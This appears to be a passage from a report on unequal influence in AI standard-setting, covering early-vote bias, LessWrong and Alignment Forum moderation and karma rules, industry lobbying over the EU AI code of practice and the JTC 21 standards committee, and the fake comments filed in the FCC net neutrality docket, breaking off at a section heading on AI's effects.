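There is much stronger evidence that early votes matter. *Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports a randomised experiment on a news site where users vote each other's comments up or down. The site resembled Reddit, and the researchers manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. Each new comment received a fake up vote, a fake down vote or no fake vote, as Science News' *Online ‘likes’ multiply themselves* explains.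 Since chance decided which, the three sets were about equally good on average, and any later difference in their scores came from the fake votes.

The first person to see a comment with a fake up vote was 32% more likely to vote it up than the first person to see an untouched comment. This is a relative increase, so if five in every 100 first viewers would normally have voted a comment up, between six and seven would do so after a fake up vote. But the effect accumulated, and these comments ended up with ratings 25% higher on average. Fake down votes didn't accumulate in the same way, because other users corrected them. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, describes the result as path dependence, meaning that a comment's later ratings depend partly on the ones it happened to receive earlier.

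Five allies who vote for each other's posts in the first hour could therefore gain a lasting advantage, mostly from the later votes of honest users who do not know they are helping. If the site puts the highest-rated comments at the top, more people will also read them. However, the experiment tested votes on comments about news, and the size of the effect varied with the topic. Engineers who know a draft well may be harder to sway. Higher ratings also do not prove that readers changed their minds about the subject of a comment.

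### Wearing people down

Someone who repeats an objection for weeks can outlast people who disagree but have other work to do, especially if their employer pays for the time. Even a polite critic has an advantage, because a question may take a minute to write and an hour to answer properly.

The best-documented dispute over this in AI safety took place on LessWrong. In August 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, banned the prolific critic Said Achmiz for three years. Habryka wrote in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* that he had spent around a hundred hours almost every year for seven years trying to change how Achmiz commented. His best guess is that answering a critical comment to readers' satisfaction takes about five times as long as writing one. The critic can also stop at any point, while an author who stops replying may seem to have no answer.

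Habryka believes that votes make this worse. He thinks that by the time an argument is about three replies deep, nearly all the votes come from moderators and a very small group of highly active users. An author whose replies are downvoted can easily mistake that group's opinion for the whole site's. This is Habryka's impression, because votes on LessWrong are anonymous and he says he looks at the voting data only to investigate abuse.

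Achmiz defended his comments in passages that Habryka quotes, arguing that asking someone to define a term or give an example isn't an attack, and that he asked such questions because nobody else did.

It is hard to establish how many people Achmiz drove away. One former reader, whom another user had encouraged to tell the story, wrote under Habryka's post that fear of Achmiz accounted for perhaps an eighth of the decision to leave. The moderators had reportedly counted another writer among those he drove away, but that writer denied it in *Three Missing Cakes, or One Turbulent Critic?* and was more inclined to blame the moderators' handling of a different dispute.

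The burden on moderators is clearer. An earlier ruling, *Moderation notes re recent Said Duncan threads*, says the moderators had spent hundreds of hours over the years working out how to moderate Achmiz and one other user. The ruling drew 560 comments. LessWrong then limited Achmiz to three comments per post per week for three months. Few standards bodies could spend that much time on two people.

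### Specialist language

The former reader left LessWrong mainly because of the effort of learning all the concepts. The site advises new writers to learn the basics of its approach to reasoning and read a selection of its core essays. It holds newcomers who write about AI to a particularly high standard. The Alignment Forum recommends four series of posts to beginners. One person who followed this advice in 2021 commented that the first series was a confusing place to start.

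Researchers have described this culture but have not measured how many people it puts off. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how the field's ideas spread through web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on their work and adds that close networks and shared jargon help give the community influence, but that heavy reliance on trust and reputation could leave everyone with the same assumptions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building its own intellectual world, the field avoided academia's problems but may have lost some of academia's strengths.

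A standard on testing models would be much longer and vaguer without technical terms. But it is harmful when people who know the terms assume that someone who doesn't use them has nothing to say. A nurse who reports that an AI system's warnings appear too late may not know whether this is a problem of robustness, reliability or human oversight. Her report is still useful to the drafter, and a moderator can find the right clause for her.

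### How LessWrong and the Alignment Forum favour established members

On LessWrong, members earn points called karma when other people vote for what they write. LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, last updated in April 2024, shows that people with more karma also have more powerful votes. Everyone can cast either an ordinary vote or a strong one:

| Voter's karma | Ordinary vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
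| 0 | 1 point | 1 point |
| 1,000 | 2 points | 6 points |
| 10,000 | 2 points | 9 points |
| 100,000 | 2 points | 13 points |
| 500,000 | 2 points | 16 points |

If each of the five opponents in the earlier example had 1,000 karma, their strong votes would together be worth 30 points, as much as the votes of 30 newcomers. Karma also grows with how much someone writes, so a person with thousands of mildly popular comments can have a stronger vote than someone who wrote one excellent analysis.

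LessWrong also limits how much newcomers can write. Under the rules in *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong*, as of January 2025, people with less than 5 karma may write up to three comments a day and two posts a week. Anyone whose total falls below zero may write one comment a day and one post every two weeks. Some stricter limits apply only if several people have downvoted the user, so that one opponent can't silence them. But a moderator admitted that this safeguard can fail for people who write a lot. They collect a few downvotes even if most readers like their comments, and then a single strong downvote can be enough to trigger a limit.

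One user in the same discussion complained that a correct technical statement may lose points because voters don't know enough to recognise it as correct. The moderator called this a "legitimately tricky problem", since cranks also write comments that look technical. A standards forum would have the same difficulty with any clause that only a few participants understand.

LessWrong's moderators also review newcomers' first contributions before they appear. Software rejects posts that seem to be machine-written, and in early 2026 LessWrong extended this check to members whose posts otherwise go live without review (*New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*).

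The Alignment Forum, which the same team launched in 2018 for technical research, is much more selective. Its *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, which dates from 2021 and was still on the site in November 2026, says that 50 to 100 members can post and comment without review and can promote other people's posts from LessWrong. Working professionally on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on human values, isn't enough to qualify for membership. The forum usually offers it only after several existing members are excited about someone's work. Everyone else can submit posts for review, which may take a few days, or post on LessWrong and hope that a member promotes them.

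### Do these rules reward insiders or protect quality?

Critics say that the rules favour people who are already well known. *Weighted Voting Delenda Est* ("weighted voting must be destroyed") complains that big names are overrepresented on LessWrong's front page and at the top of its comment sections. The Effective Altruism Forum, which serves a movement that tries to do the most good it can, uses the same voting software. A post there, *Revisiting the karma system*, similarly argues that the most active users are probably also the most committed to the movement's beliefs, so giving them stronger votes amplifies groupthink that would exist anyway.

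Admission to the Alignment Forum has also drawn complaints. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a researcher describes being refused after a long and opaque process. The researcher had co-written a post that appeared on the forum but couldn't reply to comments on it there. The forum now lets people join the discussion of their own promoted posts, but this doesn't make its choice of members any clearer. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, someone who had approved applications lists several ways in, including having a name that the approver recognised from good alignment work.

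Supporters of weighted voting reply that an open site with equal votes would fill up with poor posts and be easy for outside groups to swamp. One reply to *Weighted Voting Delenda Est* says that people who have "proven themselves" should have more say than most people on the internet. In an April 2025 poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, Toby Tremlett called karma an imperfect but helpful sign of good judgement and said he usually agreed when a post's score fell below zero. His agreement is weak evidence for this view, because someone who shared the powerful voters' tastes would usually agree with them whether or not they were right.

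LessWrong's moderators also point out that members reward good criticism of the site's prevailing views. In 2025 Habryka gave the example of Paul Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which he said was the second most popular post of all time. Its popularity is evidence against the charge that voters simply punish dissent. But Christiano also wrote one of the four series that the Alignment Forum recommends to beginners, so his success doesn't show how voters would have treated an equally good criticism from a stranger.

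The supporters' case is reasonable for a research community, which can choose whose judgement it trusts, but weaker for a standards body, which needs to hear from the people its standard will affect. Habryka tells members who dislike his decisions that they can leave, and that leaving probably won't matter much to them. People affected by an AI standard can't opt out so easily. A standards forum could still use weighted votes to decide what staff read first, but it shouldn't report the scores as public support.

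### When persistence is useful

A frequent poster may be the only person who has read the draft closely. Habryka himself credits Achmiz with helping to stop LessWrong from becoming a place where people only praise each other. Several users said he asked obvious questions nobody else would, and *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”* argues that anyone who can't explain an idea to him probably doesn't understand it. Others predicted that the ban would reduce criticism rather than improve it.

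One regular critic announced that they were quitting in protest. Supporters of the ban asked the critic to stay, because the criticism was as useful as Achmiz's and came without the sneering. The supporters evidently objected to something in Achmiz's manner, not to frequent criticism.

A drafter can make a similar distinction by looking at what a frequent poster's later comments add. The five opponents' 160 posts might identify forty separate mistakes in the draft, which the committee would otherwise have to find itself, or they might all repeat one objection that other people have already answered, which leaves the committee one point to consider. The Gini coefficient is 0.60 in both cases. As with Regulation Room's serial commenters, the drafter should check that the objection has actually been answered before dismissing the repetition.

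To limit the influence of repeated posts, a committee can keep a list of the separate points in a discussion, with the number of people who made each one, their reasons and the committee's reply. A participant who repeats a point then adds nothing to the list unless they give a new reason. Bridging-based ranking, which favours statements that win support from people who usually disagree, could help staff find points with broad appeal. It could also miss a correction that only one participant is qualified to make, so a committee member still has to read the unpopular posts.

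## How do companies and other well-funded groups gain influence?

A company can pay several people to comment on a forum, while a determined hobbyist has to do it in their spare time. It can also meet the standard's drafters privately, where nobody else can answer its arguments. Showing that companies do these things is easier than showing that the standard is worse as a result.

The two best-documented cases in AI are the European consultation on a code of practice for general-purpose AI and the committee that writes technical standards for the EU's AI Act. Neither was quite a community forum, since participants in the consultation needed approval and could hardly reply to each other, and the committee is an expert working group. But both dealt with AI rules, and a standards body that opened a forum would probably hear from many of the same companies.

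### When does influence count as capture?

To show that some participants have captured a standard, one needs evidence of three things:

1. Unequal access. Some participants could reach the drafters in ways that others couldn't.
2. A resulting change. Because of that access, the text differs from what it would otherwise have been.
3. A loss to the public purpose. The change makes the standard worse at what it was meant to do.

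*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar definition of capture for government policy, in which industry influence must have led to an outcome against the public interest. Under this definition, a bad policy isn't capture if companies had no part in it. The paper adds that companies' involvement is often useful.

A high share of industry participants is at most evidence of unequal access. If 60 of a committee's 100 members work for companies, those 60 may disagree with each other, lose the argument, or be right. A company that corrects a faulty test method has changed the standard's text and may profit from the change, but everyone else who relies on the test benefits too.

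Outsiders usually find it hard to prove that access changed the text, because they can't see the draft that would have existed without it. The best evidence is a close match between what a company requested and what the drafters then wrote. Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, report such a case from outside AI standards. Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope sought a secrecy provision for data on the environmental impact of individual data centres, and EU law now contains one. The public loses information as a result, but a written request alone doesn't prove that Microsoft and DigitalEurope had better access than others.

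Losses are hard to judge when people disagree about what a standard is for. Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve, and the experts named 14 goals, including innovation, legal certainty and the prevention of harm. A change that advances one of these goals can set back another.

### How money becomes influence

The simplest advantage companies have is paid staff time. When a long draft arrives with a short deadline, a large company can give the legal passages to a lawyer and the testing methods to an engineer, while a charity's only policy officer has to read everything. *Coded for Privileged Access*, by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in the EU, quotes someone at a non-profit who said that large technology firms' policy teams outnumber those of all civil society organisations combined, though this was an impression rather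 than a count. In an open forum, the same advantage would produce participation inequality, with paid staff writing a disproportionate share of the comments.

A company can also send several employees to the European committee. If it has branches in several countries, it can join each country's national standards body, and each body may send people to the committee. *Bias baked in* (2025), by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, reports an expert's account of people from seven countries who raised their hands together, voiced similar opinions, and turned out to share a line manager. A chair looking for consensus could easily mistake this for agreement among seven countries.

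Companies can use their control of technical information in two ways. A company may withhold what it knows, such as how it collected its training data, so that drafters can't check its claims. It may also offer text before anyone else does. Kris Shrishak, who took part in standards work for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, explained that drafting often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company with an internal policy can submit it, and everyone else then discusses changes to its wording.

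Private meetings let a company make its case without a reply, and they matter most before there is a public draft. In a study reproduced in *Ex Parte* (2014), Susan Webb Yackee argues that interest groups influence proposed US rules at this early stage and sometimes keep subjects off the agenda. People who comment later may not know what has already been dropped. Private meetings can also matter after the public has commented. According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms That Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*, Haeder and Yackee found that more lobbying of the White House office that reviews US rules was associated with larger changes to those rules.

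Finally, a company can fund groups that agree with it. It may pay fees to a trade association or think tank, or support academics who already held its views. Nobody has to change their mind for this to work, because the money makes some honest voices louder than others. A drafter who sees a company, an association, a think tank and a professor on the same side may count four independent opinions. (If the company hides its role in running the campaign, this becomes astroturfing.)

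Wei and colleagues asked which of these methods AI companies use in the United States. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people in government, research and civil society:

| Method | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence through academics | 10 |
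| Controlling or selectively releasing information | 9 |

Only one interviewee suggested that companies might be deliberately delaying standards bodies. Most interviewees didn't think that US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured, though many worried about how much influence companies had.

The counts show what informed outsiders suspected, not how often each method succeeded. The interviewer gave people a table of methods before asking which ones mattered, and this may have prompted some answers. Wei and colleagues also didn't approach anyone working for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. These employees would have had reasons to play down their employers' influence, but would also have known more about it.

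### The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many different tasks. The AI Act imposes duties on the companies that provide them, and the voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can meet those duties. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*. The European Commission's AI Office ran the process, which began in September 2024 and had four working groups.

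Corporate Europe Observatory and its partner LobbyControl investigated the process by interviewing insiders and reading confidential lobby papers. They found that the AI Office had approved nearly 400 organisations to take part. Most of these attended large online meetings, where they had to submit questions in advance through a polling tool called Slido. Other participants could vote for questions, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Participants had no chat, couldn't unmute themselves, and could react to a speaker only with emojis.

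The consultation brought hundreds of organisations together but gave them almost no way to discuss the draft. They couldn't easily organise outside the meetings either, because they had no full list of participants. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked people up afterwards to find possible allies.

Model providers also had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the working groups. Fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, made up nearly half of the reported invitees. Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that other participants never received minutes of these workshops, despite a promise to share them. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, and learned there that only minor changes were still possible.

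The text also became weaker between drafts:

| Subject | Earlier wording | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that providers had to assess | A risk for "potential consideration" |
| Datasets bought or borrowed from others | Copyright due diligence | "Reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information |
| Copyright infringement | A ban on infringing uses of the model | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output |

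Google and Microsoft had both asked for the change on discrimination, in identical words. That is much closer to proof of influence than anything in the public record on NIST's misuse guidelines. But the companies made the request in papers they sent to EU member states, so the papers don't show that the provider workshops produced the change. Governments may have passed the request on, or the Commission may have wanted a lighter code anyway. In February 2025, after criticism from Meta and Google, the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, promised the code would create no extra burden. The US government also opposed the code, but its letter to the Commission, described in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025), became public in late April, after the third draft.

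The companies also had power outside meetings because they could refuse to sign the code. A voluntary code achieves little without the main companies, and Meta's top lobbyist had said that Meta wouldn't sign without significant changes. Anyone who writes a voluntary AI safety standard faces the same problem, however fairly they run their forum.

People disagree about whether these changes harmed the public. Under the third draft, a provider needed to check for discrimination only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights organisation, objected that providers would decide for themselves what was foreseeable. The companies argued that the earlier requirement went beyond the AI Act. If so, the drafters had a good reason to remove it. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice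 for General Purpose AI* notes that the final code describes itself as guidance that doesn't extend existing obligations. On copyright, writers and AI companies both had money at stake, so a gain for one side isn't necessarily a loss to the public.

Industry also complained about access. In January 2025, Google told the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered model developers. That was true, but the numbers matter less when developers have separate meetings with the chairs. A lobby paper in the German parliament's register, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, objected to the code's content, warning that it could impose overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules.

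Two of the chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Nuria Oliver, had defended the project after the first draft, arguing that providers would have to reduce risks they were "uniquely placed to address". This justifies talking to providers at length, but not keeping the minutes from everyone else. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain was less critical than the campaigners. He said one could see the process as a compromise, because the AI Act hadn't required the Commission to include civil society at all.

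Corporate Europe Observatory also questioned the role of the consultants who supported the AI Office. One of them, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award while working on the code. Sources said the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments, which would have given them some control over what the drafters noticed. There is no evidence that they slanted a summary, and Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, said such ties aren't automatically a conflict of interest. The Commission hadn't answered Corporate Europe Observatory's questions when the group published. In June 2025 the two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

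Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, wrote that the Commission had given a few leading US companies privileged access near the end of the drafting process. The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed it. The companies didn't get the copyright chapter removed. One of the chapter's five measures requires providers to identify and respect authors' reservations of rights when they collect material from the web, according to EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service. The campaigners mostly reported the companies' successes. A fairer test of influence would compare how many of each group's requests the drafters accepted and rejected.

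### The committee that writes standards for the AI Act

The AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to manage staff, but leaves many technical details to "harmonised standards". A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the part of the law that the standard covers. Two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee, JTC 21, to write these standards.

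Nobody has published a full list of members. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who appeared to belong to the committee:

| Sector | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else (by subtraction) | 29 | 20% |

People from companies and consultancies made up 55% of the committee experts found in the online search. The Commission put the total at more than 200, so the search missed many. Consultants may also be more likely than civil servants to name the committee online, because they have more to gain from advertising this work, such as new clients, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect such bias.

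In January 2025 the European Commission acknowledged that industry still provided most of the participants, but in a February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman it cited an internal questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half. The membership may have changed, or different people may have answered. The category "independent" could also include some of the consultants whom the campaigners counted with industry. The results are on a closed platform, so outsiders can't check them.

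National delegations vote on JTC 21's drafts, so membership alone doesn't give someone a vote. Each delegation takes its position from a committee at home. Civil society had 4% of the seats on the French committee and two of the 89 on the British one. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. A head of delegation must present the national committee's agreed position, but usually has more time than other members to influence it. An officer of one national committee said that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards.

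Civil society groups described several obstacles. One participant waited nine months for access to documents. Experts typically pay for their own travel. The EU funds four organisations to represent consumers, workers, small firms and environmental interests, but they can't vote and don't automatically get into ISO and IEC, where much of the text originates. Even so, civil society members told the campaigners that they were active in the working groups and made a positive difference.

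According to an expert on JTC 21, US technology companies pushed the committee to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, for the AI Act. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard. It mainly covers risks to the organisation, while the AI Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. The Commission ruled it unsuitable, and JTC 21 wrote a separate standard. The companies used their better access but did not get the text they wanted. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year, and some interviewees suspected that large companies welcomed the delay.

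The replacement, EN 18286, became the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it has applied since 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. An undated 2026 summary from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 JTC 21 documents as published and 35 as still under development. The standard on risk management is among the 35.

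The pressure to finish has made it harder for newcomers to influence the remaining texts. In October 2025 the Technical Board of CEN and CENELEC let JTC 21 publish a draft without a final vote if the public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment, had a positive result. The board also asked for small drafting groups of experts who were already active, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). When the committee skips the vote, it will address outsiders' comments in the standard's next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Companies may therefore rely on a mistake until the revision, even if someone spotted it during the enquiry. Several committee members warned that the shortcut could undermine consensus, according to the law firm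 CMS.

In a letter dated 30 April 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, acknowledged the efforts to include more groups but said that public access to minutes and membership remained an important issue (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). The Commission has since proposed new transparency rules and stronger duties to include small firms, civil society and academics (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*). The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree to the proposal.

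### What happens when everyone can comment?

Groups can have the same formal right to comment but unequal influence. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined more than 30 US federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that comments from businesses influenced the final rules, while comments from others did not. Business influence was also greater when businesses supplied a larger share of the comments.

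This study is the best quantitative evidence on the subject, though it covers older rules outside AI. It examined comments submitted separately, so it can't show whether discussion would have helped the less influential commenters. Businesses' influence might partly reflect the quality of their comments, which are usually more detailed than citizens' comments. The study found unequal influence, which is only part of what capture requires, because an influential comment doesn't necessarily harm the public.

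Other research on US rules suggests that business influence has limits. *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (Yackee, 2006), a study of 40 rules and 1,444 comments, found that interest groups had less influence when Congress paid attention. Few politicians are likely to read a technical AI standard, so interest groups may have more influence over it. Maraam Dwidar found that agencies respond particularly to coalitions of different kinds of organisations, according to the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*. A charity with little money might therefore do better to write a joint comment with a small-business group and a professional association than to send a longer one alone.

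### Does the test apply to advocacy groups and foundations?

Wei and colleagues' definition covers only industry, so it would exclude a standard influenced by a rich foundation. *Brainrot* (2026) uses a broader definition that includes other special interests, and notes that think tanks, charities and academics also try to shape AI policy. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds professions whose income AI may threaten, such as lawyers and teachers.

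Suppose a foundation funds three think tanks and a university centre, and all four tell NIST that a draft should concentrate on biological weapons. They may sincerely believe this, and the foundation may have funded them because they do. But a drafter who counts them as four independent organisations makes the same mistake as the chair who counted seven countries. If the foundation's staff also met the drafters privately, access was unequal. To establish capture, one would still need to show that the funding or the meetings changed the text and that the standard protects the public less well as a result, for instance because it neglects discrimination.

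Google's complaint that other stakeholders outnumbered model developers on the EU code doesn't show that advocacy groups changed the text, or that the public was worse off as a result. Corporate Europe Observatory also had an interest in the outcome, but it did compare the companies' requests with the drafts.

Sincere advocates and self-interested companies may also want the same rule. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, calls this "bootleggers and Baptists", a phrase from the economist Bruce Yandle. Baptists support a ban on selling alcohol on moral grounds, and bootleggers support it because they profit from it. Similarly, a safety charity might support an expensive test because it catches dangerous models, and a large developer because smaller rivals can't afford it. The drafter needs to know whether a cheaper test would catch the same models. Only three of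 Wei and colleagues' interviewees discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and most were more worried about rules that were too weak.

### Why drafters still need the developers

Developers know things about their models that outsiders can't easily find out, such as which safeguards failed during testing and what a proposed test would cost. In a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, von Knebel argues that anticipating new risks may require people who work close to the most advanced systems. Regulators struggle to hire such people because private companies pay more. The Commission says that companies are the main users of harmonised standards, and that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21 would exclude AI providers.

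This is a convincing case for letting developers take part, but it doesn't justify every advantage they have. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing on another technology where a company's experts mixed helpful information with points that served the company's goals. A drafter can ask for the evidence behind a claim, publish as much of it as is safe, and let other people respond. For example, if a developer says a test takes six months, an independent laboratory may be able to say whether that is true. Some information about dangerous capabilities or trade secrets has to stay private, but the drafter can still publish who attended a private meeting, what it was about, and which changes they requested.

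### Disclosure, limits per organisation and paid participation

Disclosure is the cheapest of the three remedies. Each participant could state their employer, any client paying for their time, and any major funder with an interest in the draft. JTC 21's online platform lists the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer. Under its code of conduct, participants who use unpublished information from a meeting may not reveal who else was present, or whom those people work for, without consent. The Commission objects to applying its expert-group rules because they would exclude people with conflicts of interest, but a duty to declare interests would not exclude anyone.

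Disclosure would have let the chair see at once that seven speakers worked for one company, but it would not have given anyone else more time to read the draft. Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees doubted that transparency alone could curb industry's influence. Disclosure could also deter employees who want to criticise their own company. A forum could let them post without publishing their names once a moderator has privately checked their interests.

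The forum could go further by allowing each company, including its subsidiaries, one official position on each clause, however many employees take part. Limiting the number of people from each company is less attractive, because five engineers from one developer may know about five different things. It would also change the overall balance only modestly. In Corporate Europe Observatory's sample, Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four current representatives each, and Amazon, Philips and DEKRA had two each. Cutting each of them to one person would remove 12 people and reduce the combined share of companies and consultancies from 55% to about 50%.

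Companies could get around either limit by hiring consultants or relying on trade associations, so the limits work only if participants disclose their clients and funders. The same disclosure rule should apply to groups funded by foundations. Each grantee can still give an opinion, as long as drafters know which grantees share a funder.

Paying for participation deals with the shortage of time directly. The EU gives the four organisations representing consumers, workers, small firms and environmental interests a total of about €4.2 million a year for standards work on all subjects. An official evaluation found that this mostly covers their costs, but Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the funding is often insufficient. Their participation in technical work has increased along with the funding, and Small Business Standards, one of the four, now leads the working group responsible for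 the standards on risk and quality management. Nobody has shown how much the money changed the content of the standards, and the organisations still report that they lack skills and that long procedures are costly.

A body like NIST could start on a smaller scale by paying a patients' group or a small company to spend a few days reviewing the clauses that affect them. It should pay for the review whatever the reviewer concludes, and disclose the payment like any other. The money would help most before the first full draft is written. Without such a review at that stage, a company with a ready-made policy can supply the wording that everyone else has to argue about.

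## How do fake accounts, mass campaigns and machine-written posts distort the input?

The companies that tried to influence the EU's AI rules mostly did so under their own names. A campaign can also submit comments in the names of people who never agreed to them, or use software to write thousands of comments that look independent. Nearly all documented cases of these tactics involve formal comments filed with US government agencies on subjects other than AI. The main evidence from an online discussion is an experiment on Reddit in which AI accounts posed as people.

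### Mass, machine-written and falsely signed comments

People often call all of these comments fake, but they cause different problems. The usual classification comes from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on their procedures. ACUS's *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) separates three types:

- Mass comments arrive in large volumes, often as identical or nearly identical texts from an organised campaign.
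- Computer-generated comments have content that software produced instead of a person.
- Falsely attributed comments carry the name of someone who didn't submit them.

A comment can be all three at once. Steven Balla, who co-wrote a report on the subject for ACUS, said in Nextgov's *Spamming democracy* (2023) that this overlap is what people are really concerned about. A comment can also be only one of the three. For example, someone who asks a chatbot to write a single letter and signs it has sent a computer-generated comment without deceiving anyone about who supports it.

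A mass comment campaign can be legitimate, because a person who agrees with a charity's letter and sends it has expressed a real opinion. *Public Pressure* finds that most comments on US federal rules are part of organised campaigns and resemble petition signatures more than careful deliberation or spam. Organisations mobilise people to write, nearly always in support of more detailed lobbying. ACUS stressed that it didn't regard widespread participation as a problem, and suggested that organisers could submit one comment with many signatures. Balla told Federal News Network that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gets a similar result by posting a single record for each campaign, with the sponsor's name if known, the number of comments and a sample.

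A campaign is astroturfing if the organiser hides their role, but even an openly organised campaign normally adds only one argument. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) therefore proposes that agencies count form letters as a sign of public interest but not as separate technical evidence.

### The net neutrality docket

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging for faster delivery. More than 22 million comments arrived, and New York's attorney general, Letitia James, concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake, as Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reported at the time. The fakes came from three sources:

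| Who produced them | Position on repeal | Fake comments | Names on the comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing firms working for the broadband industry | For | More than 8.5 million | Real people's |
| A 19-year-old student in California | Against | More than 7.7 million | Invented |
| Unknown | Against | More than 1.6 million | False identities, many with foreign addresses |

Broadband for America, an industry group whose website lists AT&T and Comcast as members, spent $4.2 million on its campaign, or about 50 cents for each fake comment. According to internal documents, the group wanted to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal.

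The industry's lobbying firm used lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details for marketing. These companies were meant to attract supporters with gift cards and prize draws. Instead, nearly all of them copied names and addresses they already had and claimed that those people had agreed to join. One used stolen data posted online. The student apparently took his names and addresses from a website that makes them up, according to MediaPost's *Broadband Industry Financed Phony Comments Against Net Neutrality*.

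James's office found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, and concluded that they hadn't broken New York law. But the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs, including complaints from people whose names the lead generators had used, and had hidden the industry's involvement. Hiding it would have made the campaign astroturfing even if every signature had been real.

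Three of the lead generators, Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media, agreed in 2021 to pay $4.4 million and change how they ran campaigns. In 2023 three more, LCX, Lead ID and Ifficient, agreed to pay $615,000 (Insurance Journal, 2023). LCX and Lead ID each invented responses for 1.5 million people. The investigation also found that lead generators from the net neutrality campaign produced more than a million fake comments on other US rules, and more than 3.5 million fake signatures on letters and petitions. LCX fabricated the responses used in about 900,000 comments to the EPA and the agency that manages offshore energy.

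According to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*, James wanted advocacy groups to get valid consent before sending anything in a person's name. She also wanted agencies to hold those groups and their contractors more accountable and to block automated bulk submissions, and lawmakers to strengthen the law against deceptive comments.

The FCC repealed the rules in 2017. It had told New York's previous attorney general that it didn't make policy merely by counting comments. It probably didn't do so here, since slightly more of the fake comments supported the losing side. The FCC also found individual arguments among the comments. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Handan-Nader that traced about 1,200 matches between particular comments and the FCC's responses.

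But fake comments can still do harm even when the agency doesn't treat comments as votes. They made it much harder for anyone to learn what the other four million or so comments said, and they attributed opinions to people who may have held the opposite view. Political appointees and elected officials also want to know the totals, according to officials at six federal agencies whose interviews Jensen summarises in *Public Engagement on Rule Making in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. The interviewees themselves insisted that "comments are not votes" and mostly ignored duplicates.

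### What AI has changed

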